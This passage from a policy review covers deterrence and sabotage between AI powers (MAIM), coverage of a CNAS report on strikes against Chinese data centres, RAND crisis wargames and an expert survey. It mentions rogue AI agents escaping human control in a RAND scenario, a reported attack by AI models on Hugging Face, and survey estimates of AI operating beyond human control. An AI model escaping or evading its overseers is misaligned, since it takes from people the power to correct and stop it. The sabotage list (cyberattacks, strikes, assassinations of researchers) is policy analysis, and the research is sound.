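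The next step in the argument is that a rival loses whether the project succeeds or fails, because the leading state could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten the survival of its peers. Even a government that agrees with Fearon about nuclear deterrence might therefore want to stop the project, because it fears an accident.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threatened states to respond with sabotage, which they consider relatively easy. A state would first spy on the rival project to learn how far it had got. It could then use covert operations, such as cyberattacks, to degrade training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The most severe step would be a "kinetic" attack, using bombs or missiles, on the data centres.

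Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will not bid for AI dominance if they know that doing so would provoke sabotage. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would retaliate, and claim that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build AI facilities far from cities and make data centres more transparent.

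MAIM is therefore a proposal to threaten attacks, and if it works perfectly, no attack takes place. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, so governments would have to prepare to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, and defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution. A government could easily solve the tame problem first, and would then have the means to start a crisis before it had agreed with anyone on what should trigger an attack.

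The argument depends much more on superintelligence giving a decisive advantage than on it arriving soon. It would work as well for a superintelligence expected in 2045 as for one expected in 2027. Timing matters mainly because a state that sees a rival pulling ahead may want to act while it still can.

### Three premises and their weak points

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into parts that a sceptic can test one at a time. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts China as the saboteur because the United States is ahead, though the same reasoning would apply with the roles reversed. Russia may have even more reason to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete in AI itself. Delaney gives each premise a credence that assumes the previous ones are true:

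1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 0.7).
2. China therefore attacks American AI development, and delays it by at least six months (about 0.6).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 0.6).

The main objection to the first premise is nuclear deterrence. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even an ingenious attack on its launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. Delaney replies that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. He also points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than American domination. The second reply is harder to dismiss, because an AI that answers to no government may have no cities to threaten.

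Nuclear weapons may also be the wrong comparison for AGI. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects AGI to follow the path of earlier "non-kinetic" innovations, technologies that add to the international security landscape without being physically destructive weapons. If so, Chinese leaders would have reason to worry about American AGI without expecting it to leave them defenseless.

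Against the second premise, the obvious objection is that China would fear escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and AI facilities are so bound up with the economy and the armed forces that an attack might look more hostile than its planners intended. The reply is that China could start small. Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity, and thinks China would be far less likely to use the later ones:

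- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- deniable sabotage, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power grids
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continental United States

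Starting small would also help with the problem that AI progress is gradual. There is no obvious line that the United States would have to cross before China attacked, and American companies could enlarge their training runs a little at a time. Delaney answers that each act of sabotage would show Washington where China's limits were, and that ambiguous threats can also deter. But the attacks least likely to start a war are also the least likely to set American AI back by six months, so China might well begin sabotage without doing enough to make the second premise true.

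Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. The norm against such strikes may be weakening. The South China Morning Post reported that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But these attacks are a weak precedent for a peacetime strike on a nuclear power, because Iran was already fighting and did not hit American soil.

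The third premise fails if sabotage does not work. American companies could move their work into hardened underground data centres or spread it over many sites, and Washington might assume China was bluffing. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that protecting it would take enough time and money to let China catch up. He also thinks American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than dominating the world, and that China could make it easier for Washington to back down by slowing its own AI development in return. He concedes that hawks might prevail if backing down looked weak.

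Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM delays American AI by six months or more, which is the product of the three credences (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The same credences imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. This unresolved confrontation between two nuclear powers is therefore about two-thirds as likely as sabotage working as the theory says. The credences are one researcher's guesses, and the second depends partly on the third, because China is less likely to attack if it expects severe retaliation.

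Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. The recommendation leads to some odd policies. Under it, the United States should not give its AI laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity, because China needs to be able to see what they are doing and stop them without a missile strike. The United States should also make Beijing more worried about a race to superintelligence. It is hard to imagine an American security official proposing either policy. Aschenbrenner's advice to lock the laboratories down against Chinese spies is much closer to how such officials usually think.

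### What the CNAS report recommends, and what the press reported

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes considers the case in which China gets ahead. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, starts from more modest premises than Hendrycks and colleagues. He treats near-term AGI only as a working assumption and does not expect it to bring automatic dominance.

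Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A government that wanted to stop a rival would presumably act in the second phase. But he warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct, observable moment. Washington could then have a plan to act just before China reaches AGI, but never know when to use it.

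The executive summary makes nine recommendations, including an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to steal the technology if China succeeds first. The summary and introduction do not mention sabotage, bombing or military strikes. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter that promoted the report on 2 September, does not mention them either. It features an article in which Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urge President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI.

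Press accounts of the full report describe the strikes. The South China Morning Post ran the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". In the newspaper's paraphrase, Stokes wrote that the government should consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

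Other outlets quoted the report directly. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quotes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and a passage on how a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack. Both quotations describe what a state could do, without recommending it. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes the report's warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

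Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September. According to the South China Morning Post, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start to determine how much they would have to know about China's progress before espionage or strikes could be justified. Working out what evidence would justify an attack is closer to planning one than holding an exercise is, because an exercise can end with the conclusion that no intervention is worth the risk, though agencies also make many plans they hope never to carry out.

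He added that thinking through the particulars would help policymakers work backwards from the technology to policy, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. Wilkins combines this remark with a sentence about bombing crossing "a major threshold" in US-China relations and presents both as part of Stokes's argument in the report, but the newspaper reported that he made the remark at the event. Wilkins also writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but the report expressly avoids that judgment.

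Some headlines presented an option for study as a recommendation. On 4 September, the AI incident monitor of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, carried an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). AI wrote the entry's summary, which carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the OECD's official view. A week later, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German article whose title means "mad proposal", reported that Stokes was proposing strikes. The same day, the technology site TechRadar published Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), with a headline that attributed those words to a former Obama official.

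Stokes did raise the option of strikes, but only wanted the government to "consider whether and when" to use them, which is much weaker than a call to bomb. The difference matters most in China, where the portal China.com ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres"). WinFuture reports that Chinese state media also condemned the paper and likened attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism. A Chinese official who saw only this coverage could reasonably conclude that American strategists wanted to bomb China over AGI, even if nobody in the US government had adopted the idea.

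American critics also objected to the substance. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, told the South China Morning Post that striking data centres over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". His objection is to attacking preventively, so it would hold even with perfect intelligence about China's progress.

### Resilience and mutual restraint

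In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller reject the premise that a country must either get AGI first or stop its rival from getting it. They trace much of the danger to the expectation that the first state with AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to weaken that advantage by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they evolve.

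Their model is the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable as the superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so that their forces could survive a first strike. A government whose forces can survive an attack has less reason to strike first on an ambiguous warning. They apply the same reasoning to AGI, suggesting that Washington could watch China approach a breakthrough without concluding that it had to attack immediately.

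Rideout and MAIM therefore give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM requires them to be vulnerable, because a state cannot threaten a project it has no means of stopping, while Rideout recommends making them resilient to attack. If AGI would not give one state a decisive advantage, Rideout has the better argument, since vulnerable data centres only tempt an attacker. If superintelligence would leave every other state helpless, resilience looks much worse, because it would protect the leader's bid for dominance and might push a frightened rival from cyberattacks to missiles. A country that had fallen behind also could not count on withstanding whatever the leader did.

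Advocates of mutual restraint dispute a different premise, that racing is in a country's own interest. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would make catastrophes more likely, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. They also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think international cooperation would deliver most of the benefits that racers hope for at much lower risk. They do not reject MAIM entirely, since they leave room for carefully designed deterrence.

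Another argument for restraint is that a government which believes superintelligence would be decisive has reason to fear its own programme too. If an AI system could overpower a great power's armed forces, a government that lost control of it could not defeat it with its own forces. AI would probably give such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave people the least time to notice and correct faults. A race adds pressure to finish before the developers know how to keep control.

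A country determined to race can argue that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, the more careful country should do so first, and each country tends to think that it is the careful one. This argument is a real difficulty for restraint, because a promise to stop is worth little if the other side can continue in secret. Some papers in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describe traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and propose other models, such as an "AI cartel".

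Restraint and MAIM both require each government to see enough of the other's AI programme to detect cheating. Delaney lists verification research among the few measures worth funding whatever one thinks of MAIM. In his best case, the two countries agree to a long slowdown while each keeps the ability to sabotage the other. The threat of sabotage might help keep both countries in the deal, but it would also give them a motive to hide or disperse their data centres, which would make the deal harder to verify.

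All of these papers are advice from people outside the offices that would order an attack. Headlines about a "former Obama official" make Stokes's report sound closer to government thinking than it is, since the administration he served in left office in January 2017. The authors are also self-selected, because analysts who expect little from AGI seldom write strategies for surviving it. An official could order the exercise that Stokes recommends as a routine precaution while seeing only a 10 percent chance that AGI is near and decisive. Another could leave the report unread. Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to begin assessing the intelligence they would need, but his report is not evidence that either agency agrees with him.

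## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

RAND has been running exercises much like the one Stokes recommends since at least spring 2025. For two hours, officials and analysts play the president's senior security advisers, and RAND's staff present them with a crisis involving AGI or something close to it. In autumn 2025 Rich Girven, who works on the games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total in the hundreds. The exercises give researchers a rare chance to watch officials respond to news that AGI is near, though only in fictional scenarios.

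### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player takes one of the committee's posts and speaks for its interests, but doesn't have to prepare or imitate any real holder of the job.

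The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world that otherwise looks like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, then discuss courses of action drawn up by their fictional staff. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider and recommend a course of action to the president. The facilitator also asks whether they still agree with what they said in the first turn.

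A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts then compare notes from several runs and look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished the government had, and the plans they wished already existed. RAND chose this approach because it expects Washington to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", which is a reason not to read the results as forecasts of what a real committee would do.

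The players are a mixture. RAND starts its invitation list with officials whose offices deal with AI policy, then adds agencies that AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommend and policymakers who have shown an interest in AI. The four Robot Insurgency runs, which began in spring 2025, had these players:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
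| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Some participants in RAND's exercises had experience of national security decisions, including former deputy secretaries and serving officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. But 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, and in the third run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials. The views that RAND attributes to "participants" are therefore often those of people much like the ones who write the strategy papers.

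### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario that bears most directly on AGI and rivalry. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported the results in October 2025, when RAND had run it six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. OpenAI's president reportedly made a similar claim in real life a year later.

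Players saw that they had to judge whether China's timetable was technically credible and whether the American company had built what it claimed. They debated what was holding AI companies back. Many wanted capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also debated how the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

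The scenario is useful because RAND's designers told players that AGI was imminent, or at least that serious people said so, but left them to decide whether it would be decisive. Players in the same room, with the same briefing and the same 12-month timeframe, gave different advice, and much of the difference matched their views on decisiveness. According to Predd and colleagues, players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

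Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were instead prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* forecasters disagree in the same way.

Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who takes it to mean superintelligence may feel that the opportunity to act will pass before the normal interagency process finishes.

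The second turn resembles the case that most worried Burdette and Demelash, in which a state has AGI and fears losing its monopoly. If the company is right, the United States is ahead, and China has promised to catch up within the year. Under their theory, players who believe in a lasting first-mover advantage should now feel more pressure to act against China than they did in the first turn. The association that Predd and colleagues found fits the theory, but "more aggressive" can describe both an emergency programme to build power plants and an attack on a data centre, and players who favour the first would not necessarily favour the second.

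It is also unclear whether players' beliefs about AGI shaped their advice or the advice they already favored shaped their beliefs. A player who has long worried about China may arrive wanting a tough response and be drawn to the first-mover argument because it supports one. Another may distrust confrontation and therefore focus on the risk of losing control of the AI. Players like these would produce the pattern in RAND's notes even if beliefs about AGI did not influence anyone's recommendation.

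### Stealing, disrupting and finding out who did it

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, published in March 2026, drew responses closer to sabotage. Players favoured acquiring the rival's model or disrupting it. Stokes recommends theft, among other measures, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threatened states to resort to disruption, so the players' choices fell near the middle of the range from spending to air strikes. Theft may only be a way to catch up, but disruption meant to hold the rival back is preventive action.

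The arithmetic of preventive war would also predict this preference, since covert action can be worthwhile at a much lower level of confidence in the threat than open war. But a player in a game can recommend disruption without asking whether the operation would work, whether the victim would trace it, or what the victim would do next, questions a real committee would spend weeks on.

The Robot Insurgency runs show that a response can depend heavily on facts unrelated to how advanced the AI is. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China had done it, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, players wanted a broad coalition that included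 China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

Smith and colleagues report that players regarded mobilising against China and collaborating closely with it as mutually exclusive. In the second turn, players learned that rogue AI agents were to blame, and in all four runs they called for international cooperation that included China. The most alarming AI in the series, which was already taking over factories, made players want to talk to China, so people who fear AI do not necessarily fear China.

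Uncertainty did not reliably calm the players, though. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Patell and Guest hope that doubt about whether a rival will ever become dangerous will restrain a state considering an attack. The players' doubt was much more urgent, because 26 people had already died and they did not know whether another attack would follow.

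### Other scenarios

In the rest of the series, players have tended to worry about the subject RAND gave them. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a game in which 119 players across ten runs faced the accidental release of an AI-designed virus and a scramble for similar weapons. Those players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

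The Viral Uplift players also disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and their advice depended partly on which view they held. This resembled the dispute over decisiveness in Two Moonshots. In both cases, the players could agree that the technology had arrived and still disagree about how much it changed.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the same format in which 15 to 20 senior policymakers at a time played cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and in the second turn a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The officials debated when the attacks became a national crisis, how to act against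 a company their government had promoted, and how to judge a model when the only detailed risk assessment came from its developer.

RAND's European exercise did not include a race to AGI, so its players never had to decide whether to stop a rival from getting it. Their responses therefore don't show that Europeans are calmer about AGI than Americans. Both European and American players wanted independent ways to check what AI developers say. Two Moonshots players wanted such checks before acting on a claim of AGI, and the European officials felt the lack of them when they had to assess a dangerous model. Officials who ask for evidence before they act are less likely to rush into a response, but RAND's notetakers listen for missing capabilities, so they are bound to find some.

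CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a similar exercise in Canada. The think tank held the full-day event in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet. Officials close to the top of an allied government evidently thought advanced AI was worth a day of their time, though this is more a sign that they were paying attention to it than that they were alarmed.

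### Games with opponents, and games about timelines

Before RAND started, the best-known game about a race to advanced AI was Intelligence Rising. Players usually form four teams representing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and big technology companies. In 2024 its developers published the lessons facilitators drew from 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) highlights two. First, the technology company teams generally end up racing, and they emphasise safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Second, government teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The developers say this outcome has become a growing concern.

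In Intelligence Rising, players on the losing side sometimes attacked over AI, as the standard theory of preventive war predicts. But "sometimes" could mean two games or twenty. The developers also built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI, so they would see a race that ends in war as a successful lesson. Teams will also take risks to avoid losing a game, whereas a Chinese or American president who falls behind in AI still has a country to govern and may therefore be more cautious.

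A crisis game at Stanford's Hoover Institution gave AI a smaller role. Between August 2023 and November 2024, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas (*AI GONE AWRY Game*) had players from government, the armed forces, industry and academia work through rising tension between China and the United States over Taiwan. The players had to decide how best to use a new AI tool. AI might affect how such a crisis unfolds, but the crisis is about Taiwan, and many American officials would probably find that easier to imagine than a war over a training run.

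RAND's Breakwater game, from April 2026, makes beliefs about AGI timelines part of its design, which is an advance for studying how claims of imminence affect decisions. In a Day After exercise, the crisis always falls within the next 12 to 18 months, so no group plays a world in which AGI is thirty years away, and analysts can't tell how much of a group's urgency comes from the date. When beliefs about the date can differ within a game, analysts can at least check whether the advice varies with them. The difficulty from Two Moonshots remains if players bring their own beliefs, because people who expect AGI soon probably differ in other ways from people who don't.

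### How much the exercises can prove

Games are good at showing how people reason. A player who proposes to disrupt a Chinese model has to defend the idea to someone playing the Treasury secretary, while a survey respondent can just tick "strongly agree". RAND's researchers argue that games are particularly useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem, and Two Moonshots supports this. It revealed the dispute over first-mover advantage, and showed that urgency depended on definitions, without players having to be asked about either.

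Crisis exercises are weak evidence that claims about AGI cause officials to feel threatened. Officials must hear a claim and believe it before it can lead to a policy, and RAND's exercise ensures that players hear the claim and does much to make them accept it. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report a Chinese programme with a budget and a deadline, and a player who spent the two hours insisting that AGI was impossible would disrupt the exercise. A group's sense of urgency may show only that people respond to an emergency when told there is one.

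Two Moonshots also had no comparison group. RAND ran it six times, but never with a later deadline, such as China aiming for AGI by 2045. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the aggressive advice came from the short deadline, how much from the decisiveness argument and how much from the words "Chinese Communist Party" and "$200 billion". Smith and colleagues also changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs, which is sensible when the aim is a better discussion but makes the runs harder to compare.

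Players don't lose a job, a ship or a city if they choose badly, which may make them too willing to use force. They could also be less willing than a real committee, because some of the pressures a committee would face, such as a furious Congress, an election and public demands to avenge the dead, push towards war.

RAND's Day After format has no Chinese team either, so players never find out how their recommendations, even measured ones, would look from Beijing. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. That crisis was not about AGI, but such misreadings could easily be worse with AI, where a defensive step such as moving a laboratory's computers underground might look like an attempt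 to reach AGI first.

The results are also qualitative. RAND analysts who watched the games decide afterwards which judgments mattered most. They do this openly and with peer review, but a reader cannot tell whether nine people or two confident ones held a position attributed to "participants". Philanthropists who have long worried about catastrophic AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, helped fund the Robot Insurgency work. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings. The choice of subject probably matters more than any pressure on the results, since people fund games about AGI because they think AGI might come.

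Exercises may also spread the beliefs they are supposed to study. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes this complaint about the AI companies, which were reportedly rehearsing for a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack within six to 12 months while "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson argues that in cybersecurity debates over the past thirty years, serious people have repeatedly rehearsed a disaster and the press has then taken the rehearsal as evidence that the disaster is coming.

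RAND's games are more careful than that, and their players do question the premises. But an official who has spent an afternoon in a scenario where China is a year from AGI may leave finding the idea more plausible because it has become easy to picture. RAND has run hundreds of these games and may have become one of the ways claims about AGI reach Washington. It could easily test whether the games change players' beliefs by asking them how likely they think AGI is within three years, once before the exercise, once straight afterwards and once six months later.

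### A randomised version

To measure the effect of the claims themselves, researchers would have to assign them at random. They could keep the Two Moonshots format and write four versions of the first briefing, all describing a $200 billion Chinese programme. In two versions, the intelligence agencies would judge that the programme could produce AGI in 12 months, and in the other two that it would need 20 years. In each pair, one briefing would say that the first country to have AGI would probably keep a large advantage, and the other that rivals would catch up within months. Everything else, including the facilitator's script and the list of options, would stay the same.

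Before and after the discussion, each player would privately record how threatening China seemed and rank the options, which would range from extra spending to air strikes. The group would then vote. People who did not know which briefing a group had received would score the transcripts. A fifth version could describe an equally expensive Chinese shipbuilding programme, to show how much of the reaction to China would occur without any mention of AGI.

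The number of groups is the main obstacle. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level. If every player's answer were independent, they would need about 63 players on each side of the comparison. But people in the same room persuade one another, so 12 players who have talked for two hours supply less information than 12 strangers. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

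1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of a group and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 3.2. Each side then needs about 200 players, or 17 groups.

Thirty-four groups across the four versions would therefore be enough to estimate the average effects of a short timeline and of decisiveness. RAND held 26 games on economic disruption alone in about 13 months, so that many groups is feasible. But the theory of preventive war predicts that a short timeline matters much more when AGI would also be decisive. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the timeline's effect when AGI would be decisive and its effect when it would not takes four times as many groups, about 136, with more than 1,600 players. There may not be that many people in Washington who have sat on a Principals Committee or briefed one, and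 filling the seats with junior analysts would defeat the purpose.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who also worked on the Hoover game, and two colleagues published a comparable wargame about cyber weapons in 2023, with 580 players. They varied whether teams had a cyber weapon that gave them secret access to the enemy's nuclear command networks, and whether their own networks were vulnerable. Overconfidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable. It encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, while fear did not push them into using nuclear weapons first. If AGI works the same way, the greater danger would come from officials who believe that America already has it.

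A smaller exercise would give players in the same room different sealed briefings and collect their answers before anyone spoke. The answers would then be close to independent, so about 126 players, or 11 groups, would be enough to test the effect of a short timeline. But this design would measure only what players think before colleagues challenge their views, and a survey could measure that without an exercise.

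## Surveys and strike-decision experiments

The scenario in RAND's games requires players to treat AGI as near, but a survey can measure whether people believe it is. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published survey responses from 111 people, most of whom work or have worked in national security. There is much less evidence on whether anyone would attack a rival over AI, and it comes from a few small online experiments with members of the public.

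### Who answered the practitioners' survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 survey invitations through its professional networks and to people participants suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, which had over 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered each of them $150. Sixteen answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers than they would alone.

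About 87% of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff. IST does not report what share still serve. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes survey co-author Bridget Williams as saying that "many" do.

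Respondents were also unusually involved with AI. About 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. More named technology or technology policy as their field (55%) than defence and weapons (35%). Their answers probably reflect the views of the Pentagon's AI advisers better than those of its admirals.

About two-thirds of the people IST invited did not finish the survey, and those who did presumably cared more about AI than those who didn't. About 80% of respondents, or 89 people, expect AGI by 2035. Among everyone invited, the share could range from 25%, if none of the other 239 people expects this, to 94%, if all of them do. The true share is surely well inside those limits, but the survey can't show where. IST also drew the list largely from its own contacts, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample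 probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) listed a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects the project would cover, months before IST began writing the questions.

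FLI therefore had an interest in results that showed alarm about losing control of AI and, less obviously, in results that showed alarm about China. IST's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions. Any influence from the funder is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the calculations.

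### Timelines and loss of control

IST defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains". This is a demanding standard, since a machine could do most office work as well as people and still not meet it. Respondents gave the years by which they thought AGI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

The median best guess for AGI's arrival was 2032, and about 63% of respondents expected it by then. The median date for 90% confidence that AGI would have arrived was 2040. The median forecast for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents thought it would never happen. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date, so some of these forecasts are probably rough guesses.

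The median date of 2032 is later than many company leaders and forecasters predict, so most respondents believe a milder version of the imminence claim. They might have given earlier dates if IST had surveyed them in December. IST opened the survey just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed it just before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. Part of this spread may come from different readings of the question. An agent that escapes briefly is outside human control, but it is a much smaller problem than one that nobody can ever stop. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST's press release for the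 survey, describes a permanent loss of control, with "no way to regain" it.

The release also states that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. At the launch event, according to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although their median estimate was only one in three. An official who heard only the launch would get a more alarming picture of expert opinion than the answers support.

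Most respondents do not seem to equate losing control with disaster. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

IST also highlighted that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of the 34 put the risk and their own limit in the same range, so some of them may consider the risk tolerable.

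### China and government readiness

Fifty-four percent of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% thought it would reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. Most of the 12% who chose "other" said the effect would depend on factors such as how the two countries used AI and which was ahead.

This question was the closest the survey came to AGI and rivalry, but it was only loosely related to them. It was about AI in general, and escalation could come as easily from a false warning, faster decisions in a Taiwan crisis or an American attack as from Chinese ambition. A respondent who fears that Washington will overreact to Chinese AI would therefore give the same answer as one who fears China.

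The erosion of American technological superiority by rival systems ranked third among respondents' concerns about military AI, behind decisions moving too fast for human commanders and weapons that kill without human authorisation. The published results do not cover whether the first country with AGI would keep a lasting advantage, or whether the United States should sabotage or bomb a rival's project. One respondent suggested that the decisive contest might be over whose models other governments adopt rather than who has the most advanced ones.

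Respondents mostly favoured cautious policies. Some 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were against. When IST offered four kinds of AI system to prioritise, only 10% chose systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what people mean by AGI. 38% wanted to balance speed and safety, while 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. In their written answers, some wanted to win the competition and others wanted restraint, much as the players in RAND's games did.

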